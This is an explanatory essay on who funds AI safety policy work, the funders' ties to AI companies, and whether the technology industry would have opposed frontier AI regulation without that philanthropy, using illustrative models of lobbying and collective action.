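# Would industry oppose AI regulation without safety philanthropy?

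## Who funds AI safety policy work and who opposes AI rules

Safety philanthropy is giving by foundations and individuals to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI), such as the use of AI to build biological weapons or the loss of human control over very capable systems. It funds technical research as well as people and organisations that work on public policy. Some of those organisations have campaigned for binding frontier rules, which are laws that place enforceable duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Such a law might require a developer to publish and follow a safety plan, or to report serious incidents to the state.

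Many technology companies and investors have fought proposed AI rules. They often argue that a few billionaire donors are trying to use government for their own ends, and that some of these donors have invested in an AI company that would gain from the rules. People disagree about how much the opposition depends on the donors.

### The donors

The largest funder of AI safety policy work by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Most of the money comes from the couple. In announcing its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped them give over $4 billion and had begun working on AI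 safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. AI is one of about a dozen causes it funds, alongside malaria, lead poisoning, farm animal welfare and housing.

That mixture comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement for using evidence and reason to do the most good. Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Donors in this tradition compare causes before they compare charities. Coefficient Giving asks how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how much further funding would achieve. Catastrophic AI risk did well on such criteria in 2015, when almost nobody was funding work on it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described the original reasoning as a bet on "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

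EA's reputation suffered badly when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known donors. Berger conceded that the EA label has "a lot of baggage", but he still supports the goal behind it. Many of his staff come from outside the movement.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other individual donor mentioned most often. His Survival and Flourishing Fund dates from 2019 and gives most of its grants to reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Tallinn is unusually open about wanting legal limits on AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for grant-seekers, lists priorities of his that include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, and off-switches.

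The same directory includes rough estimates of how much each funder gives to AI safety. Some money appears in more than one row because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Who stands behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
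| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit, an early investor in Anthropic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly three quarters of the 2025 money, so critics of "the funders" usually mean Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation is a borderline case because it is a charity whose wealth rises and falls with the value of an AI company. Its giving is therefore closer to company money than Tallinn's is.

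### What the money buys

Coefficient Giving's own count for 2025 is a little lower than the directory's. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, slightly more than all of 2025. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* puts the organisation's cumulative grants in the field at $330 million by 2023.

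None of these totals is a lobbying budget. The $351 million covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and the share for policy work is unclear. Technical safety research alone received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If both counts use the same categories, that is about 45% of the year's total.

The largest recent grants have gone to research organisations. Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, will receive $160 million for work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Policy grants can be much smaller. Under Coefficient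 Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which covers policy, law and international coordination, a typical grant is $200,000 to $2 million a year.

Even a small grant can place someone close to a legislator. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship that would train people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology and help them find full-time posts in federal agencies, Congressional offices or think tanks. The placements lasted six or twelve months and were renewable. Open Philanthropy paid the fellows' salaries, directly or through a partner organisation, and the expected duties in Congress included drafting legislation. The programme followed older models such as the science fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, for which 100 offices competed over 30 fellows in 2019. But those older schemes had no single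 donor with a particular worry about AI, and the fellowships of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also funded, later drew hostile press coverage.

Until 2023, the AI safety sector focused heavily on technical research rather than public advocacy. Then ChatGPT made AI a political subject, and two public statements shaped the debate. The Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Campos and Schiff describe a rapid increase in Open Philanthropy's grants for policy and governance in the same period.

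### Ties between the donors and the AI companies

Safety donors and AI companies have had ties from the start. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre for research on extinction risk from AI, when its founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

The first link that still causes trouble for Open Philanthropy is its March 2017 recommendation of a $30 million, three-year grant to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) said openly that the partnership mattered more than the money, because if very powerful AI came soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied risk.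 It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Investors from the same circle funded the company. Anthropic (2021) announced its first large round, $124 million, in May 2021, led by Tallinn with Moskovitz among the participants. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. Anthropic also listed Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's close associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors in that round.

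In 2024, the FTX estate sold its Anthropic stake, which had cost $500 million, for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). This transfer removes their most obvious route to personal profit, though the value of their charitable funds still depends in part on how Anthropic does.

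People moved as well as money. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky had joined Anthropic that January. He had left OpenAI's board in 2021 and was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. His job included work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the dangers of its models.

Coefficient Giving may soon receive money from Anthropic's co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Smith calls it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and says it is likely to receive part of the fortunes that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create. Berger denied that it is an Anthropic foundation ("We're definitely not") and said that it had no comparable personal stake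 in the rivalry between the two companies.

Despite these ties, safety advocates have long quarreled over the 2017 grant to OpenAI, according to Campos and Schiff. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology the donors feared. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised $30 million elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant at least secured a voice on safety. Advocates are also divided over Anthropic, which some regard as the most careful developer and others as one of the main causes of the AI race.

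### Who opposes binding rules, and who supports some

The most persistent opponent is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, argue that rules for frontier AI would burden small companies and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. Meta, which based much of its AI strategy on publishing models this way, lobbied against SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI bill. Trade associations including TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce also lobbied against it. These groups represent hundreds of firms and let individual members oppose bills less visibly.

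OpenAI has supported some AI rules and opposed others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in May 2023 to license the most powerful models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz have both funded a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

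David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has been the best-known critic in government. He favoured preemption, meaning federal law that overrides or forbids state law on the same subject. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening the public to obtain rules that suited it.

Anthropic is the main company that has supported AI rules. It asked for substantial changes to SB 1047 and gave the bill qualified support only after lawmakers amended it. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a lighter California law that centres on disclosure. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also publicly supported SB 1047.

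### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a private interest bends regulation to its own benefit and against the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. One way it can do this is by imposing fixed costs. If a law required every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on audits, that would take 0.2 per cent of revenue from a company with revenue of $5 billion, but half from a start-up with revenue of $20 million. The large company may still come out ahead if the start-up leaves the market.

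Opponents of frontier rules make this charge against Anthropic, and made it against OpenAI when Altman asked for licences. A foundation sells nothing, so their case against the donors rests on the old Anthropic investments and on the people whom the grants place in and around government. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that such experts "could then get hired by the regulators down the line". He was describing a public service, since government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, but a hostile reader would see a donor choosing the regulators.

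Andreessen combined the two charges in a 2023 essay, using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from the bans. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want barriers to competition. The comparison lets an opponent accept that the donors are sincere and still argue that their work helps others profit.

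Safety advocates accuse the AI industry of capture in return. They point out that capture usually comes from the industry a law would regulate, and that the AI industry is paying lobbyists and funding campaigns to keep laws weak or stop states from passing them. They often cite Sacks, an investor in technology companies who shaped federal AI policy. Companies answer that they are defending innovation from badly drafted bills. Each side can easily show that the other has influence. It is harder to show that the influence brings private gain at the public's expense, because that depends on whether the rules are good, which the two sides already dispute.

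### Two answers

One view is that industry would have opposed these rules even without safety philanthropy. Binding rules cost developers money, can delay their products and expose them to legal penalties, so companies and investors had enough reason to organise against the rules, whoever proposed them. On this view, the donors were a convenient target, and opponents would otherwise have found another.

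The other answer is that the donors helped the opposition grow and made its case more persuasive. Their concentrated wealth, their place in a controversial movement and their ties to Anthropic let opponents name an adversary and accuse it of self-interest. Otherwise, on this view, fewer politicians and start-up founders would have joined the opposition, and the companies would have found it harder to present their own interests as the public's.

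## What the counterfactual question asks

"Industry would have opposed AI rules anyway" can mean that companies would have had the same reasons to resist, that they would have organised as well and spent as much, or that they would have made the same accusations against the same people. Safety donors could have had no effect on companies' reasons and a large effect on their organising, spending and accusations.

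The counterfactual baseline is the industry opposition to AI regulation that would have existed without safety philanthropy. Nobody can observe it, so any claim about the donors' influence is an estimate of the difference between that baseline and the actual opposition. Estimates of the share caused by the donors range from nearly all to none.

| Claim | Without the donors, opponents would have |
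|---|---|
| Funding created the opposition | had little reason to organise |
| Funding activated and organised latent opposition | had the same interests and beliefs, but organised later or less well |
| Funding changed only whom opponents attack | fought equally hard against somebody else |
| Funding made no difference | fought equally hard against the same people |

Latent opposition consists of interests and beliefs that would lead people to oppose a rule but that nobody has yet organised. It includes a start-up founder who would hate a compulsory audit but has never heard of a bill that requires one.

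### Did the donors create the conflict?

David Sacks makes a version of the argument that funding created the conflict. According to Fortune (2025), he says Open Philanthropy's money bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. If so, the donors created the demand for rules and industry is only responding to it. Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. This is weak evidence for his explanation because the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. Americans may also dislike AI because of jobs or schoolwork rather than the catastrophes that worry the donors. Comparing the United States with other rich democracies, where the donors spent much less, would be more informative.

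Some people who share the donors' concerns also blame their own side. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that strategies built on gaining power become harder to carry out as more people compete to control AI. Commenters on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, went further and argued that safety advocates had started the conflict with industry by seeking influence.

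Mike Levine disagreed with them, writing that power-seeking "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", because the industry had always had commercial interests at stake and an ideological dislike of being held responsible. He accepted that it was fair to ask whether seeking influence had strategic downsides, but rejected the idea that it had made enemies of people who previously had no quarrel with AI safety.

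The commenters had a reasonable case. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement in favour of developing AI as fast as possible, is an example that fits it. Some of its followers came together to defend openly published models after safety advocates criticised publishing models this way. Developers who publish their work may have had no view about AI safety donors until people close to the donors proposed to restrict them. Others in the safety community doubt that the criticism explains much of e/acc's growth.

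The commenters also pointed out that opponents do not choose their targets at random, and were more willing than Levine to assume that opponents act in good faith. If opponents sincerely believe that a rich and secretive network is trying to control AI, the network's actions should affect how hard they fight. Levine agreed that the choice was not random but thought opponents chose whichever target would help them win. He wrote that they would attack EA "even if EA were not seeking power and influence".

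Levine's evidence was an attack on Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state AI safety law called the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Opponents used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, to accuse Bores of being too close to Palantir. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's appeal for donations and volunteers, contains the same complaint about the attack and adds that Bores used to work at Palantir. Lonsdale is very unlikely to think that working there is disgraceful, so the episode supports Levine's view of how opponents pick their messages. But it isn't evidence about whether they would have raised the money without safety donors to fight.

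Levine's two positions are in some tension. If power-seeking activated the opposition, less of it should have meant a later or weaker fight, but if opponents would have attacked EA regardless, restraint would have gained nothing. He may have had different parts of the opposition in mind, since restraint could delay the organising and still not spare EA once it was under way.

The view described earlier, that the donors are a convenient target, implies that funding changed only whom opponents attack. Few people claim that funding made no difference, though something like that claim came up in *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, an EA Forum discussion of Sacks's criticism of an AI safety campaign group. One commenter called EA and Donald Trump's political movement "natural enemies", because EA tries to widen people's moral concern to foreigners and animals while Trump's movement narrows it to "real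 Americans". The conservative EA member who had started the discussion replied that descriptions like this were why EA had alienated so many conservatives. They were discussing a political movement rather than companies, but the reply suggests a problem with any claim that hostility was inevitable, since people who expect hostility may provoke it.

### Whose conduct counts as normal

Levine also objected to the question of who "created the conflict". He argued that blaming AI safety advocates means assuming that "unfettered industry is the natural order of things", which makes any attempt at oversight look like a pre-emptive strike.

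People tend to see whoever departed from normal behaviour as the cause of a quarrel. If an unregulated AI industry is normal, the campaigners for rules departed from it. If governments normally regulate dangerous products, as they do with medicines and aircraft, then the companies that want to be left alone are asking for something unusual. A commenter on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* similarly complained that its reporter treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as "weird and possibly nefarious".

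This is a good objection to blaming the donors, but a weaker objection to the counterfactual question, which only requires a clear description of the world without them. A historian can ask whether a strike would have happened without a particular organiser and still think the strikers were right. Levine's own statement that power-seeking "activated and organized" the opposition is also a causal claim, and it could be true whichever side behaved badly.

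### Two paths and three comparison worlds

Donors can increase industry opposition by funding policy work that makes AI bills more likely. If nobody introduces a bill, companies have much less to fight.

Donors can also increase opposition to a bill even if its text and its costs for developers stay the same, because opponents can tell a wavering legislator that a billionaire is behind it.

"Without safety philanthropy" is therefore ambiguous about what happens to the bills. On the most literal reading, the donors never funded AI policy and legislators introduced fewer bills as a result, which closes both paths. Legislators would still have introduced some bills, because they get ideas from elsewhere and some would have acted after ChatGPT's release anyway.

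Now suppose the same bills existed without the donors, perhaps because a senator wrote them unprompted. Comparing this world with the real one isolates the effect of the donors' involvement from the effect of the bills themselves. People who say industry would fight any binding rule need this comparison too, because their claim is about how companies respond to a rule once it exists.

In another possible world, the same donors back the same bills but are less visible. Donors deciding how to give will care most about this case, because they do not plan to stop giving. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht described Washington's AI safety policy world as a handful of advocacy organisations. He warned that if newly rich employees of AI companies pour money into those few groups, they risk "inviting forceful backlash". By his argument, donors could be less conspicuous if they supported a wider range of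 organisations. Hiding their giving might well make things worse, because exposure would strengthen the accusation that they are trying to capture government.

Even without the donors' policy grants, opponents could have used the collapse of FTX and the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. In the discussion of Sacks's attack, one participant used Wikipedia page views to compare public interest in EA at different times. Interest during the latest attacks seemed smaller than in November 2023, and much smaller than when FTX collapsed. Page views measure curiosity, however, and others in the discussion doubted that people who attack EA on social media look it up on Wikipedia first.

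### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison. Suppose a frontier AI bill appears with probability 0.8 if the donors are active and 0.3 if they are not. Any bill draws 10 units of resistance from companies that dislike its contents. If opponents can also tell the story about the donors, they add 3 units, or 1 unit if the donors are less visible. Expected opposition is the probability of a bill multiplied by the resistance it would meet.

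| World | Chance of a bill | Resistance to a bill | Expected opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors as they are | 0.8 | 13 | 10.4 |
| Same donors, less visible | 0.8 | 11 | 8.8 |
| No donors, same bills | 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 |
| No donors, fewer bills | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 7.4. The rules account for 5.0 of this, because the donors raise the chance of a bill by 0.5 and each bill draws 10 units of opposition whoever backs it. The story accounts for the other 2.4, because it adds 3 units to a bill that appears with probability 0.8.

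In this example, companies would fight any rule, bringing 10 of the 13 units (77 per cent) against a bill that no donor has touched. Most of the opposition also traces to the funders, since 7.4 of the 10.4 units (71 per cent) would disappear without them. Two people could therefore cite these figures against each other while agreeing on all the facts.

Extra bills, which the donors wanted, accompany 5.0 units of the gap, so a donor may accept that resistance as necessary for having a bill at all. The other 2.4 units bring no benefit.

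The division between the paths also depends on the order of the calculation. If we add the story first, while bills are still rare, it contributes only 0.9 (0.3 × 3) and the rules then contribute 6.5 (0.5 × 13), for the same total of 7.4. The 1.5 units that move from one path to the other are the extra hostility that the story causes towards bills that exist only because of the donors. It makes little sense to assign them to one path alone.

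The most important guess is the chance of a bill without the donors. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.3, expected opposition without them would be 7.0, and the donors would account for only 33 per cent of the total. Most of their effect would then come through the story. Someone can therefore be sure of the companies' motives and still not know how much the donors matter, because that also depends on how many bills legislators would have written by themselves.

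A source's share of the resistance may also be a poor guide to its effect on the outcome. Suppose a governor vetoes any bill that draws more than 12 units of resistance. The bill then fails only because of the story, even though the story supplies less than a quarter of the resistance. If the governor vetoes anything above 9 units, the companies' resistance is enough to defeat the bill without the story.

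The model leaves out, among other things, that companies can organise before there is a bill, and that a story opponents develop in one state can help them in the next. It also leaves out that donors may reduce opposition, for example by paying for expertise that makes a bill cheaper to comply with.

### Two ways in which "anyway" misleads

Sometimes an event has two causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination. For example, two fires might reach a house at the same moment, either of which would have burned it down. If we ask of each fire only whether the house would have burned without it, we will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

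Similarly, a senator might vote against a bill both because large employers in her district oppose it and because she believes that a billionaire wrote it. Either reason alone could have been enough to decide her vote, so proof that companies had a strong enough motive to oppose the bill does not show that the story about the donors had no influence.

The simple test is still useful for the donors' own decisions. In the senator's case, the donors would gain nothing by becoming less visible unless the employers also changed their minds.

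A cause can also bring forward an event that would have happened later anyway, which is called hastening. A frost may kill a tree in March that a drought would have killed in August. If Levine is right that the opposition was always latent, something else might eventually have organised it, such as an accident followed by a strict law, or a bill from a legislator with no connection to the donors. Safety philanthropy would then have affected when the fight happened more than whether it happened.

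The date when organised opposition begins can matter a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that opposition sets supporters of AI rules back 10 units a year, and that it began in 2025 but would have begun in 2028 without the donors. The donors' effect is then 30 units, even though they make no difference from 2028 onwards. Those would be the years in which legislators wrote the first frontier AI laws and argued about preemption. Someone could sensibly think that, without the donors, the industry would not have had a super PAC by 2025 but would have had one by 2030.

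Donors may also have hastened the bills. Without them, legislators might have written similar ones a few years later, after a serious accident, when public anger might have weakened industry resistance. The donors did not want to wait for an accident to happen first.

### Four tests

Nobody can observe the baseline, so the evidence about it has to be indirect. The most direct comparison is with AI rules that safety funders had no part in, such as rules on deepfakes or hiring software. If companies spend similar amounts and use similar organisations to fight those rules, much of their resistance does not depend on the donors. This is a way to estimate the 10 units in the worked example. The comparison is imperfect because rules differ in what they cost companies, and a company may fight a copyright law harder than a safety law because it has more revenue at risk.

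Comparing different rules that the same funders supported also helps. If opponents mainly react to the donors, they should resist a light disclosure law about as much as a strict liability law, but if they mainly react to the burden, they should resist the lighter law less. California's SB 1047 and the lighter SB 53 allow such a comparison, although the politics of AI changed in the year between them.

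Opponents' statements are useful evidence only alongside information about whom they influence. A company that would have opposed a bill anyway loses nothing by mentioning Open Philanthropy. Mentioning the funder adds to the opposition when it persuades someone undecided or makes an existing opponent work harder. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said that his colleagues had become more realistic about the technology, and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots". His objections to the policy and the fear behind it don't depend on who paid for the campaign. But organisations that the donors fund helped bring that fear to Congress, so his scepticism may be partly a response to their work.

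The last test is which side organised first. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* described the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that began with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. By then safety donors had funded policy work for years and California had already fought over SB 1047, so the order of events fits the claim that their funding turned latent industry opposition into organised opposition. But it also fits other explanations. The cryptocurrency industry had run a similar election campaign in 2024 with no AI safety donors to provoke it, and ChatGPT had given both donors and companies a reason to enter politics.

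## Why companies and investors resist binding rules on advanced AI

Companies would have reasons to fight a binding rule on frontier AI even without Open Philanthropy. Some costs, such as audits, fall on every developer the rule covers, while others matter mainly to particular firms or their investors.

### What a frontier rule costs

Companies resist binding rules partly because compliance costs money. A developer has to write a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities, keep records and perhaps hire an outside auditor. For the largest developers, this costs little compared with training a model, and they already do much of the work voluntarily. Small companies, however, rarely have compliance staff. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.

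Waiting for approval to release a model can cost an AI company more than the paperwork does. A new model may have only six months before a competitor releases a better one, so a three-month wait would halve the time in which the company can charge extra for it. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. Rules for releasing new models were among the main subjects of AI companies' lobbying that summer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Companies tend to describe delay to policymakers as a national problem. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports the usual argument that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China.

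Liability is harder to budget for, because nobody knows how much a court might award. A general-purpose model may also have millions of users, and its developer cannot foresee what all of them will do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that governments should regulate the uses of AI, and that holding developers liable for what other people built would stop development. Supporters of liability reply that the developer is often the only party able to make a model safer and will take more care if it has to pay for the damage. Some companies accept this argument. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) mentions Bria AI, an Israeli firm that endorsed a bipartisan Senate bill setting out a right to sue AI companies for harm.

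Disclosure rules can hurt companies even when they seem inexpensive to follow, because competitors can read the documents too. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as one reason. Details of the training data can also help copyright owners who are thinking of suing.

Limits on open-weight models threaten some companies' strategies. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of such a model. The developer cannot recall or shut down downloaded copies, so a law requiring developers to be able to do so may amount to a ban on publishing weights. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta published its models partly to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. Opponents of limits also argue that open models help the economy grow, since small firms can build on them cheaply.

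Venture capital firms have a further reason to worry, because they buy stakes in many start-ups, expect most of them to fail, and rely on a few enormous successes. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 50 AI start-ups, and each has a 2 per cent chance of returning $1.5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. The fund expects to get back $1.5 billion in total. If a rule lowers each start-up's chance of success to 1.6 per cent, the expected return falls to $1.2 billion.

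These numbers are invented, but they show why investors may campaign when founders do not. If a $5 million campaign makes the rule 5 percentage points less likely, the fund gains $15 million on average. Its stake in any one start-up gains only $300,000, too little to justify the campaign.

Frontier rules usually apply only to developers above some threshold of computing power, spending or revenue. Most start-ups will never reach it, so supporters of the rules think investors exaggerate the danger to them. Investors can reply that start-ups depend on open-weight models from bigger companies that the rules cover. They also warn that a later legislature could lower the threshold, though that objection applies to almost any regulation.

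Companies have an incentive to overstate all these costs while a bill is pending, and the real costs depend heavily on its wording. But their resistance depends more on what they expect a rule to cost than on what it would actually cost.

### Why the companies organise before the public does

Many people who dislike a law do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups organise and others don't. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. A member will pay for the whole campaign only if its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost.

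Suppose that defeating a rule is worth $1 billion to AI developers and the campaign costs $20 million. A company that gets 30 per cent of the benefit gains $300 million, so it will pay for the campaign even if its competitors contribute nothing. Now suppose the rule would spare the American public $10 billion of harm. That is about $30 per person, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist, so the public doesn't organise even though it has ten times as much at stake.

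Olson also noticed that large associations often attract members by selling them services such as advice or insurance, and lobby as a sideline. This fits the US Chamber of Commerce, which existed long before anyone proposed rules for frontier AI. In 2025 it had 91 lobbyists working on AI, more than any other organisation (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). It didn't have to build an organisation to oppose AI rules, because it could assign its existing lobbyists to the issue.

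The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by who pays for them and who benefits.

| | A few people benefit a lot | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: organised opponents face an unorganised public |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby and few people notice | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

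Frontier rules mostly belong in the top right-hand cell, because a few developers pay and the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone. Wilson thought that laws of this kind needed a policy entrepreneur who could rouse the public and put the opponents on the defensive. His theory therefore predicts that industry will oppose such rules whoever proposes them, but also that they will seldom arise without an entrepreneur. Safety philanthropy has paid for much of the entrepreneur's work on AI.

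Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s, was an entrepreneur of this kind. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life, and its president apologised to a Senate committee in 1966. Nader had no billionaire backer, but the company attacked him because he was causing it trouble. This supports the view that AI companies would have found somebody to attack even without safety philanthropy.

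### Why the industry divides

Other theories predict that some companies will want regulation. George Stigler, discussed earlier, listed benefits an industry can get from the state, including subsidies and control over new competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. An industry may also want the state to restrict substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. Free open-weight models are substitutes for the closed models that companies sell access to. A rule that made open-weight publishing difficult would help OpenAI or Anthropic and hurt Meta, even if all three faced the same audit costs.

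Bruce Yandle, a former government economist, added in 1983 that firms seeking such rules do better with sincere allies. He called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", the phrase that Andreessen later applied to AI. Economists often illustrate it with the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, which in effect made new coal power stations install equipment for removing sulphur. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power stations from switching to cleaner western coal, and the rule suited them because it required the equipment whatever coal a station burned.

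The evidence that AI companies seek rules in order to exclude competitors is thin. Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues mentioned using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said companies were not yet trying to build barriers through regulation because their products were not yet profitable. Another thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we’re talking about billion-dollar training runs", since training costs already keep small firms out. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, and the first expert's argument weakens as companies' revenues grow.

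The interviewees gave other reasons a company might support rules. It might care about public safety, want to embarrass a competitor whose behaviour was unpopular, or want its existing practices made law, so that it would spend nothing extra while competitors had to catch up. The last reason applies to large developers, which already test their models and publish safety policies, but not to start-up investors. Large firms also value predictable rules, and many would rather have one federal standard than fifty state laws.

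Industry therefore does not oppose every rule, but public support for regulation can also mislead. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and other interviewees thought large corporations had more control over these associations than small companies did. A large company can endorse regulation in its own name while an association it helps fund lobbies against the bill.

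Companies that disagree about rules for frontier AI may still agree on other issues, such as infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbies on data center policy. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft and Google belong to the newer AI Infrastructure Coalition.

### How companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they think about them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy such as lobbying and private meetings came up in 13. Influence through universities, which depend on companies for research money and computing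 power, came up in ten, and companies' control over information about their own products came up in nine.

A former congressional staffer said companies preferred to argue about technical details, where they know far more than the government, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Opponents of regulation also present the engineers who build AI as the only people who understand it and describe outside experts as out of date. This use of status came up in seven interviews.

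People also move between government and industry. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Industry money also pays for some technical posts in government, much as Open Philanthropy's fellowships did. The former staffer thought that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. So funding technical staff doesn't reliably produce stricter rules, whoever pays for them.

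Only four interviewees regarded donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. One cited Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would give money to like-minded candidates and oppose those who wanted to "kill America’s advanced technological future". According to that interviewee, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

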